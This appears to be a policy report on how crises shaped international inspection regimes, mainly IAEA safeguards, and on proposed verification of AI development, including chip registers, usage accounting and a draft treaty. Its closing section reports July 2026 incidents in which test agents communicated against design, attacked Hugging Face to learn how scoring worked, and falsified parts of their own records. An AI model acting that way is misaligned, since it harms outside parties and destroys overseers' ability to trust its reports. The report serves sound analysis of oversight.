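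The state would still need an enrichment plant, which is much harder to acquire than the uranium. But exempt states still followed the pre-1992 rule on new plants, so the state could wait to report the plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. Mayhew also points out, with Iraq in mind, that much smaller amounts of material can be useful for weapons research.

### A repair with the text ready

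The agency's staff had discussed this weakness among themselves during Programme 93+2, the review of safeguards that began in 1993, but did not raise it formally with the Board until their safeguards report for 2003. In May 2005 ElBaradei sent the Board a paper that explained the problem and offered two ways to fix it.

The paper favoured abolishing the exemption, so that every state would submit regular accounts and accept routine inspections. The alternative was to keep it on stricter terms, which the staff had already drafted. ElBaradei had no credible information that any exempt state was working on nuclear weapons. But of the 75 states with the exemption in force, only 20 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and even those 20 did not have to provide an initial report.

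The Board agreed in June that the exemption was a weakness but did not choose a remedy. Its vice-chair, Jacek Bylica, then led much of the consultation with governments. In early September the staff held a seminar on the legal, technical and financial questions. Some small states had no national system for nuclear accounting and worried about meeting new obligations. Governments also considered whether to act on a structural weakness alone, "rather than waiting for a country-specific problem to appear". On 20 September the Board adopted the stricter terms.

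The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists three main changes. A state can no longer have the exemption if it has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. It must submit an initial report on its nuclear material and provide design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. The agency also regains the right to inspect. In response to comments from members, the staff removed two other requirements from the draft. An agency official said keeping them "would not have added anything substantial", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* (2005).

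The Board acted before any violation had occurred, but after Saudi Arabia's application had made the problem hard to ignore. On 16 June, during the meeting that discussed the loophole, Saudi Arabia signed an agreement with the old exemption. The United States, the European Union and Australia had resisted the agreement during months of haggling, AFP reported in *UN Atomic Agency Signs Limited Inspection Agreement With Saudi Arabia* (2005). Board members had misgivings but had to approve it, according to Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections*. The agency was then investigating Saudi Arabia, among other countries, as a possible customer of Khan's network, though it had found no evidence of secret nuclear work there. The staff had known about the weakness for about a decade, so the Saudi application probably helps to explain why the Board acted when it did.

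### Twenty years of amendments

The Board immediately stopped approving agreements on the old terms, but states that already had the exemption had to agree individually to change it. Only seven had accepted by the end of June 2006, and some took much longer. For example, the agency wrote to Benin in December 2005, and Benin amended its protocol in September 2019, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023).

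Nuclear Engineering International reported that 15 states still had small quantities protocols on the old terms at the end of 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the number at 13 on 30 June 2025, with another 86 states on the revised text. Some states still had the old terms in June 2026, when the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged them to update or give up their protocols.

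The agency has stopped drawing safeguards conclusions for these states because it lacks the reports and access to support them. The states no longer get the yearly finding that their declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This puts some pressure on them to change, but a government with no nuclear industry may not care much.

### Was Committee 25 a response to a crisis?

Mayhew compares four attempts to improve safeguards and asks whether each was proactive or a reaction to an event. One of them, integrated safeguards, combined the older inspection measures with those of the Additional Protocol to avoid duplicating work.

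| Attempt | Mayhew's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, 1991–1997 | Reactive | Adopted |
| Integrated safeguards, 1998–2002 | Both | Adopted |
| New small quantities text, 2005 | Proactive | Adopted |
| Committee 25, 2005–2007 | Proactive | No recommendation |

Mayhew's description of Committee 25 as proactive is questionable. He calls it that because a member state started it, but his own account begins with Khan's confession and presents Bush's proposal as part of the response. The description is partly justified, since the committee was meant to consider future threats in general and not just smuggling. But Khan's network exposed a gap in existing checks, and Bush made his proposal a week after Khan confessed, so Committee 25 followed a crisis by the definition used for the other cases here.

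Four cases are too few to show whether governments should wait for a shock before trying to strengthen inspection. Mayhew labels the only failure proactive, which might suggest that waiting is better. But if Committee 25 counts as crisis-driven, the only failure followed a shock, and the one clearly proactive attempt succeeded. Counting the Saudi application as a prompt for the 2005 repair would make the comparison even less clear. The difference in preparation doesn't depend on the labels. In all three successful attempts, the Board had a worked-out document to consider, while Committee 25 was still looking for an agenda when its time ran out.

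The 2005 repair was also an easier test because it required little of powerful states. The five recognised nuclear powers and countries with large nuclear industries did not have the exemption, so they could vote to tighten it with almost no effect on themselves. Among exempt states, an agency official said, "only a few countries" had planned or existing facilities that would disqualify them. Committee 25's proposals would have needed money, satellite images and trade information from wealthier members, although the resistance Mayhew describes came mainly from developing countries.

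Saudi Arabia was probably the most influential of the states the repair affected, and it kept the old terms until 2024. According to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*, the country had announced the change at the agency's annual conference, when its first research reactor was nearly complete. Loading the reactor with fuel would have ended the exemption anyway.

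## What separates the crises that strengthened inspection from those that did not

Some crises gave inspectors new powers within weeks, some did so only after years of negotiation, and others never did. The table lists the main cases in rough chronological order. It includes the small quantities reform of 2005 for comparison, although no violation prompted it. Times are measured from the event or its discovery to the adoption of any measure that followed.

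| Crisis | What followed, and how soon | New right of entry? | Applies to | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited test ban, 10 months | No | All parties | Still in force |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Yearly reports on biological work, 7 years | No | All parties | For decades most did not report |
| Iraqi gas attacks, 1980s | Challenge inspection, agreed 8 years after the first US draft | Yes | All parties | In force, never used |
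| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two accident treaties, 5 months | No | All parties | Still in force |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Coercive inspections, within weeks | Yes | Iraq | Used until 1998 and in 2002–03 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 6 years | Yes | States that accept it | Used; in force in 144 states |
| Russia's admission of a biological programme, 1992 | Three-country visits, within the year | Yes | Russia, US, UK | Used in 1993–94, then stalled |
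| North Korea's refusal, 1993 | Monitored freeze, 20 months | Limited | North Korea | Lasted about 8 years |
| Iraq's biological weapons, 1995 | Draft protocol, abandoned in 2001 | No | – | – |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No new instrument | No | – | – |
| Exposure of Natanz, 2002 | Additional Protocol applied voluntarily, 16 months | Yes | Iran | Used; dropped in 2006 and again in 2021 |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Revised health regulations, about 2 years | No | WHO members | Still in force |
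| Khan network, 2004 | Resolution 1540, under 3 months; nothing from Committee 25 | No | All states | Still in force |
| No violation, 2005 | Stricter small quantities terms, 4 months | Restored one | States that accept them | In force in 86 states |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Voluntary action plan, 6 months | No | – | Reviews still by invitation |
| Sarin attack on Ghouta, 2013 | Special inspection rules, 5 weeks | Yes | Syria | Inspectors still at work in 2026 |
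| Chlorine attack on Douma, 2018 | Team to name attackers, under 3 months | No | Syria | Still reporting in 2026 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations and a pandemic agreement, 4 to 5 years | No | States that accept them | Too recent to judge |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | No new instrument | No, access fell | – | Inspectors kept out of the bombed sites |

Governments acted within months when their agreements did not involve inspectors, as after Chernobyl, or when the new powers covered one vulnerable country, such as Iraq in 1991 or Syria in 2013. They did not quickly agree on a new right of entry that applied to every country in any of these cases. Access that depended on a single government's consent was also easy to lose, as inspectors found in Iran, North Korea and Russia.

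General rights of entry took much longer to establish. The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, six years after the first inspection team reached Iraq. Any state can decline it, and many have. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had the protocol in force. The agency could reach its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for only 75 of them. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is subject to challenge inspection, but no government has asked for one.

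### Kingdon's policy windows

In a 1984 book on the US federal government, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave a well-known explanation of why attention to a problem so often leads to no action. He argued that policymaking runs in three separate "streams", rather than as a sequence in which officials notice a problem, ask experts for options and pick the best. Problems compete for attention, specialists work on solutions that nobody may have asked for, and elections, lobbying and public mood change what leaders are willing to do. A "policy window" opens when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close before anyone can use them, according to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

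The solution usually takes longest to develop. Specialists circulate a proposal and others amend it until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to the officials who would have to adopt it. Kingdon called this "softening". Because public attention can fade before the work is done, people who want a reform prepare it in advance and wait for a problem it might solve. Kingdon also thought a disaster was unlikely to hold attention for long unless it confirmed a worry people already had.

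The Additional Protocol fits much of this account. Concern about weak safeguards predated the Iraq crisis, which made the weakness impossible to ignore. Mayhew notes that delegates to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1990 review conference had drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards, though they did not formally adopt them. Politics were also favourable, partly because a defeated Iraq could not influence the IAEA's debates.

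The agency had no complete solution in 1991, so it began with the easiest repairs, on special inspections and the early reporting of designs. In September 1992 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked his standing group of outside advisers for more ideas. Their suggestions the following April included the routine use of environmental sampling, which the agency had first tried in Iraq. Programme 93+2 then studied and tested the proposals. In 1995 the agency's staff divided them into measures that existing agreements already allowed and measures that needed new legal authority.

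By June 1996 the staff had drafted a protocol with the measures that needed new authority. The Board debated it for twelve hours over two days and passed it to Committee 24, which met from July 1996 to April 1997. By the end, negotiators had softened the proposals considerably. The agency had once wanted states to report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, and inspectors to verify the reports. The protocol requires routine reports only of exports, with no systematic verification. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that its equipment lists also omit "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

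The six years are harder to reconcile with Kingdon's claim that policy windows are brief. Later events helped keep this one open. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 renewed the alarm, and governments wanted results before a 1995 conference on whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board also discussed safeguards at almost every meeting, so the work did not depend on public attention.

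The biological weapons protocol also had a full text, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. The anthrax letters that autumn made biological weapons an urgent public concern but did not change the US position, because US officials saw the problem as the use of such weapons, not a lack of inspectors. Kingdon's theory allows for this, because people can see different problems in the same event.

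The theory is easier to apply to past events than to use for prediction. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers define and measure its concepts inconsistently. "Favourable politics" is especially hard to apply consistently, because anyone who knows that a treaty passed can find signs that the politics favoured it.

### Testing the proposed conditions

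Rosenthal and colleagues give more specific reasons for the protocol's success. The United States pushed for it with support from the top of its government. Blix stayed involved, and his staff did the technical work. States worried about costs compromised with states that wanted a stronger agency. The five recognised nuclear powers also agreed to accept at least some of the measures, which mattered because other countries had complained of bearing the whole burden. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. It also helped that South Africa, China and France had recently joined the treaty.

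Mayhew compares IAEA reforms and concludes that governments and the agency's staff should consult often, know what problem they are solving, use the momentum of earlier reforms, and protect technical work from unrelated political quarrels.

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, study the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19. They expect lasting reform to be most likely when nobody can deny the problem, the harm falls equally on all major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and institutions for cooperation exist. The harm may also need to cross borders and have a clear cause.

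Four negotiations about inspection provide a rough test of the main conditions.

| Condition | Additional Protocol, 1997 | Small quantities reform, 2005 | Committee 25, 2005–07 | Biological protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| American leadership | Yes | No, agency staff led | Yes | No |
| Extensive consultation | Yes | Yes | Not before it began | Yes |
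| Draft text to negotiate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consent of those able to block it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Adopted | Adopted | No recommendation | Abandoned |

All four negotiations had a recognised problem to address, so that does not explain why some succeeded. Committee 25 failed despite American backing and an experienced agency, and the biological protocol failed despite six years of negotiation and a draft text. A draft was therefore not enough, though it looks useful and perhaps even necessary.

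The two efforts of 2005 are the most informative to compare because the same Board took up both that June. Mayhew partly blames political mistrust for Committee 25's failure, but that mistrust did not stop the Board from approving the small quantities reform three months later. That reform had a written text and required little of most members.

Mayhew sensibly advises insulating technical work from politics, but he may be mistaking a sign of success for a cause. He finds that delegates to Committee 24 mostly made technical and legal comments. The Board's debate just before had been quite political. India and Pakistan refused to let the new measures apply to countries like theirs, and Brazil suggested that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one. Delegates may have kept to technical matters in the committee because by then their governments wanted an agreement.

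The conditions about harm also explain little about which crises strengthened inspection. Covid-19 struck every major power, yet the World Health Organization gained no right to send in a team. Wilkinson and colleagues partly blame the dispute over the virus's origin. But no permanent inspectorate followed even when Russia admitted to its biological weapons programme. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but the treaties that followed didn't provide for inspectors. Iraq's bomb programme did lead to stronger inspection, although it had not yet harmed anyone abroad and did not threaten all the major powers equally. That may have helped, because other governments could agree on new rules without blaming one another.

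In this small group, the successes differ from the failures only in having the consent of the governments able to block a reform. Negotiators obtained that consent in several ways. They made the Additional Protocol voluntary, which Mayhew describes as a way of getting it approved. The small quantities reform mainly affected states with little nuclear industry. In the chemical weapons talks, managed access reassured governments that were worried about their secrets. When Russia used its veto to end the investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, Western governments took the matter to a conference where nobody had a veto. Among the failures, Committee 25 was open to Iran while the agency was investigating that country, and any participant in the biological weapons talks could prevent agreement.

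This condition is close to a truism, because a reform passes when nobody who can stop it does so. It is useful only if people can see the consent, or the lack of it, before the outcome, as they sometimes could in these cases. Britain, France and the United States offered to accept some of the new measures before Committee 24 began work. American negotiators were pressing for narrower declarations and tighter limits on visits well before their government rejected the biological protocol.

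### Does major change require a crisis?

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. Wilkinson and colleagues make the milder claim that lasting international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone.

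The two world wars are strong examples, but the others involve long delays. Governments set up the IAEA twelve years after Hiroshima. International inspection for chemical weapons began in 1997, eighty years after the battle of Passchendaele. If a crisis can take decades to have its effect, almost any institution founded in the twentieth century will have followed one, and the claim that crises prompt stronger inspection becomes very hard to disprove.

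There are also several counter-examples from the history of inspection:

- The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 gave parties the right to inspect one another's stations, although no disaster there had prompted it.
- Comprehensive safeguards, which the IAEA set out in 1972, brought inspectors into far more countries than the Additional Protocol did at first. Governments feared that more states would build bombs, but they were not responding to a violation that inspectors had found.
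- The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's missile inspectors in 1988 after Soviet policy changed.
- The IAEA combined its old and new safeguards measures between 1998 and 2002, and closed the small quantities loophole in 2005. Both reforms were modest.

Calling the whole Cold War a crisis would make the first three fit Chesterman's claim, but "crisis" would then no longer mean a particular event that exposes a gap in the rules. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that governments can sometimes act swiftly. This exception is less convincing because scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier. He also notes that climate change, a slow crisis with fairly clear science, has not led to adequate action.

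Even if most major reforms follow crises, few crises may lead to major reforms. Suppose governments responded to 10 out of 100 crises with a major reform, and made two more major reforms in calm years. Crises would have preceded 83 per cent of the reforms, but only 10 per cent of crises would have produced one. A government deciding whether to wait for a crisis needs the 10 per cent figure, but historians who start with important institutions and look for their origins will get the 83 per cent figure.

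### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has a complete list of crises from which to calculate how likely one is to strengthen inspection. People remember Chernobyl partly because treaties followed it, and they are more likely to forget an alarming discovery that led to nothing. The cases compared here are also well known, so they may make government responses seem more common than they are.

The studies behind the proposed conditions have the same difficulty. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote the history of one successful negotiation, with good access to its records. But we can't tell from a single success which of its features mattered, because a failed negotiation might have had most of them too. Mayhew compared four attempts, all at the IAEA. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their cases to show different kinds of response, and none involved weapons inspectors. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine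 in 64 ways, and four negotiations can cover at most four of those combinations, so several other explanations would fit the same results.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a success. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the response to WannaCry with changing how governments deal with such attacks, but find that it changed very little internationally. Both can be true, since Britain reformed its own arrangements, but anyone counting successes has to decide whether domestic reform qualifies. The Chernobyl treaties satisfied people who wanted prompt warnings but failed those who wanted foreign inspectors in Soviet reactors. The Additional Protocol reformed safeguards after a crisis, although delegates had discussed strengthening them before anyone knew what Iraq had done.

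Finally, inspection can produce the crisis. The dispute with North Korea began when the IAEA's samples contradicted the country's declaration. In South Africa, inspectors' questions helped lead the government to admit that it had built bombs. In Iran, the IAEA found uranium at three undeclared places by using rights that states had created after Iraq. Stronger inspection leads to more discoveries, which can strengthen the case for more inspection. A field may therefore have few scandals because there is little cheating or because nobody is in a position to find it. This makes it difficult to compare the nuclear field with biological weapons, where no agency was looking and the West learned the scale of the Soviet programme largely from a defector.

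## Inspection rights proposed for AI

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI, and no international agency inspects it. But researchers have worked out what inspectors could look for, mostly by adapting nuclear and chemical rules to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. The proposed agreements would usually restrict large training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to set the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up an AI model. Running the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference and uses similar chips.

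### What undeclared activity would mean

A government could break such an agreement by hiding chips, using declared chips for undeclared work, or falsely describing a declared training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors must guard against all three, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the method they check least well.

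A large hidden data centre leaves the clearest traces because it needs a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Researchers measure its size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even the 10,000 figure is uncertain, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for it and says that active concealment needs more study. A government could also spread its chips over many small sites and train a model across them.

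Misuse of a declared data centre is harder to see, because the building and the chips look the same whatever they compute. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, an inspector next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Training and inference differ in how chips use power and exchange data, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone could tell them apart if a government were trying to disguise the work.

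Research may leave almost no physical trace. A few people with ordinary computers might find a better training method, and a finished model is a file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the largest models reach terabytes, which makes copying them somewhat easier to detect, but a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Better methods also reduce the hardware a project needs. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and intelligence services might no longer find it.

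### How inspectors could check

The readiness judgments in this table draw mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | Missing or unregistered chips | Location and size of data centres | Inspectors could start now |
| Records of chip use | Large undeclared work on known chips | Timing and scale of work, and code if the checks are insecure | Needs research and new equipment |
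| On-site visits | Hidden rooms, swapped chips, changed cables | Layout and equipment | Inspectors could start now |
| Cryptographic proof from chips | False claims about what a chip computed | Very little, if the hardware is secure | Works at small scale, but not yet safe against states |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever staff reveal | Available, but of unknown reliability |
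| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Whatever spies happen to collect | Already in use |

Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Chips sold before an agreement would be harder to track, since inspectors would have to find them first.

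Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think the United States could introduce checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips within about a year. These checks would help with a treaty, but they would give Washington information only about chips it had allowed abroad, and China would need comparable assurance about American data centres.

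A register also gives a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the same risk. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its bombed sites is a less encouraging precedent.

**Records of chip use.** Inspectors would track chip-hours much as nuclear inspectors track kilograms of nuclear material. Suppose a data centre's 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 14 million went to permitted work, 400,000 remain unexplained. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, or about 2,800 chip-hours. They propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times as many, so a banned run could take as little as 280,000 chip-hours and fit within the unexplained time. To rule one out,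 inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the month's chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues would re-run random samples of the declared work on separate computers that both sides guard, and use power meters to check that the chips had not done more than the operator reported. Devices that read the data passing between chips could add detail, but the strongest versions would require new hardware. Baker and colleagues designed these methods to catch thousands of chips working for months, and they expect significant measurement error. Five thousand chips working for 90 days provide 10.8 million chip-hours, nearly forty times what a run banned under Scher and colleagues' proposed limit might use. Accounting for chip use is therefore too imprecise to enforce such a low limit on its own.

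**On-site visits.** Inspectors could compensate for some of this imprecision by restricting the equipment. Chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections only within small groups of chips (128 in their example) and slow ones between groups. The operator could still serve users, but large training runs would become inefficient. Inspectors could verify this by checking the cables, without reading any code.

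**Cryptographic proof.** A chip with a secure private key could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related technique called confidential computing lets an approved program examine encrypted data and release only an agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to test AI models in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

These proofs are only as trustworthy as the chip that produces them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security module in 2020, and that hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments have far more resources than a student, so current chips should not be the main safeguard in a treaty between rivals.

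Treaty officials could meet regularly with AI developers' staff and offer rewards for reports of violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would risk a leak. But a government might use a small, carefully watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation will reduce the number of people who need to know about a project.

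*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, written by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, and published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, is more cautious. The researchers discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they consider complementary but unevenly developed. They write that finding arrangements both countries could accept will require more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The two conclusions are compatible, because a method can work technically and still be unacceptable to the government that has to allow it.

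### A draft treaty with challenge inspections

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty.

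Under the draft, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Governments register these chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors have continuous access to declared facilities. If the treaty's technical body can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. This is much stricter than nuclear safeguards, under which a state can usually keep a reactor running during a dispute with inspectors.

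Scher and colleagues propose inspecting suspected sites elsewhere by adapting the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to another's territory. The table compares their version with older procedures.

| Procedure | Trigger | Who decides | Time to entry | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | Information "not adequate" for the agency's task | The agency and the state; the Board can demand urgent action | No fixed limit | Confidentiality rules; other protection by negotiation |
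| Chemical challenge inspection | A party's evidence of a breach | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object; accuser and accused can't vote | Up to 120 hours after notice, at an undeclared site | Detailed rules on managed access |
| Iran's 2015 deal | The agency's written concerns | Iran and the agency, then five votes out of eight | Up to 24 days after the request | Iran could propose alternatives to a visit |
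| Draft AI treaty | "Credible information about dangerous AI activities" | Consensus of the Council, initially the United States and China | 24 hours after the Council's call | Inspectors pass on only what is relevant |

The draft allows the fastest inspections once the Council acts, but its voting rule is almost the reverse of the one for chemical inspections. China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory, while other countries could not. Inspections would therefore be easiest to impose on states outside the Council and hardest to impose on China and the United States, whose mistrust of each other is the reason inspections are needed.

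Scher and colleagues probably could not have written the draft very differently, because neither country is likely to join a body that can outvote it. The draft relies instead on continuous monitoring at declared sites and on each government's own intelligence. Using a veto would also look suspicious. If suspicion remains, the draft provides for "drastic actions" in self-defence, but in Iran the use of force led to less inspection.

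The draft's protections for secrets are also less developed than the chemical treaty's. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information, and the inspected government must approve each inspector. The draft doesn't specify what a host may cover from view or how many rooms inspectors can enter on a challenge inspection. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including inspection results, so the two leading AI powers would see what inspectors found in a third country's data centres.

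The draft would protect whistleblowers much better than nuclear safeguards do. It cancels any confidentiality contract that would prevent them from reporting a violation, and has governments offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues would also have American and Chinese officials interview researchers. They compare this to complementary access under the Additional Protocol, during which inspectors may question a site's operators.

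### From a power reading to a finding

A hypothetical case shows how these clauses would work. A country outside the Council runs a data centre that it says only stores files. American analysts estimate from satellite heat images that it uses 20 megawatts of power, when storage should need about five. If each H100 AI chip and its share of the cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, the extra 15 megawatts could power 10,000 of them.

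On day 0 the United States asks the country for an explanation. The country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. On day 5 it replies that a tenant is mining cryptocurrency. Mining leaves results that outsiders can check quickly, but the country supplies none. On day 6 the United States and China agree to an inspection. The country has 24 hours to open the site, during which foreign officials may inspect people and vehicles as they leave.

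The inspectors enter on day 7, and we assume they follow rules similar to the chemical treaty's on managed access. Staff cover screens and customers' names, and the inspectors choose a random sample of cabinets to open. They only need to know whether the cabinets hold mining equipment or AI chips, and whether any AI chips they find are in the register.

If inspectors find enough cryptocurrency-mining machines to explain the power use, the matter ends. If they find thousands of unregistered AI chips, the country has broken the treaty, whatever the chips were computing. The main advantage of a rule on possession is that inspectors don't have to examine the code. If they find only empty racks and new cooling pipes, the result is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such findings in steps, starting with further questions and a focused investigation, then moving to closer monitoring,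 a temporary shutdown of data centres or partial penalties.

The procedure could fail in several places:

- Ten thousand H100s could complete a banned training run in about 28 hours, so the model might exist, and a copy might have left the building, before the first answer was due.
- The country would have almost six days to remove 1,250 eight-chip servers before anyone could search its lorries. Satellites might see the lorries, but not what was in them.
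- It could reject one proposed inspector after another, because the draft sets no limit on refusals.
- If the site were in China or the United States, that government could block both the inspection and a finding of violation.

The same power reading would be harder to interpret at a declared AI data centre. Inspectors would find the chips they expected and learn only that the chips had been used more heavily than the operator reported. To find out why, they would need reliable records of chip use and a secure way to re-run the computations.

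### Does better monitoring reveal too much?

Daley argues that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. He imagines an agreement less ambitious than the draft treaty. Under this agreement, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat check the records. Each would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own.

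Coe and Vaynman argue that access which proves a state's compliance can also expose it to its enemies, and this argument can be extended to AI. A power log that helps to rule out secret training runs might also show a rival when a company trained its models and how efficiently. If the parties agree to make the log less precise, they leave more doubt about secret runs, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand closer checks. More capable AI both eases and worsens the problem, because software that detects more cheating can also extract more secrets from the same data.

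One reply, in an article on the legal and security website Lawfare, is that privacy-preserving computation lets a government prove a claim without handing over the evidence. Baker and colleagues also propose physical limits. Both governments would inspect the design of any sensor, and the host would restrict how much data the sensor could send out. The Oxford group thinks such methods already work on a limited scale for less sensitive calculations, but would need serious investment for the most sensitive ones.

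These replies are fairly convincing for declared training runs, where the parties can agree in advance on the question and the form of the answer. They are much less useful for a suspected hidden site, which someone still has to inspect in person. They also don't address Daley's point about incentives. If a government expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance, it has little reason to warn its rivals, however well the system protects its secrets.

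### Technical work before an agreement

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a September 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, draws a similar lesson from nuclear history. The two nuclear policy specialists argue that politics has limited verification more than technology has. They still want technical work on AI to proceed even if an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose assembling technical advisers and an "expert verification exchange". They also ask AI researchers to distinguish checks on a country's civilian industry, like those the IAEA carries out, from checks that rivals make on each other's weapons. Scher and colleagues' draft combines the two, which helps explain why its Council has to both supervise the world and police its own members.

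Others had already argued for preparing early. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system first, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The next month, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

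*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on verification could guide evaders. Preparation may also achieve little on its own, since better seismology did not produce a complete nuclear test ban while governments still wanted to test. But waiting for a political agreement would be particularly damaging in AI, because both sides have to trust the equipment. China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust a sensor designed only by the other's engineers. Engineers from both countries would need time to examine the designs, try to break them and agree on repairs before either government let the devices into its data centres.

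## Would an AI crisis bring stronger verification?

Twice in July 2026, AI models under test acted against people outside the test. These incidents gave an early indication of how governments and companies respond to an AI crisis. By early December, some companies had agreed to let in more outside evaluators, but no government had gained the right to inspect another country's AI development.

### The incidents of July 2026

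Both incidents involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that errors in the test had made many of the tasks impossible, and that the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

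The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small, but most proposals for verifying AI depend on trustworthy records of what a model did.

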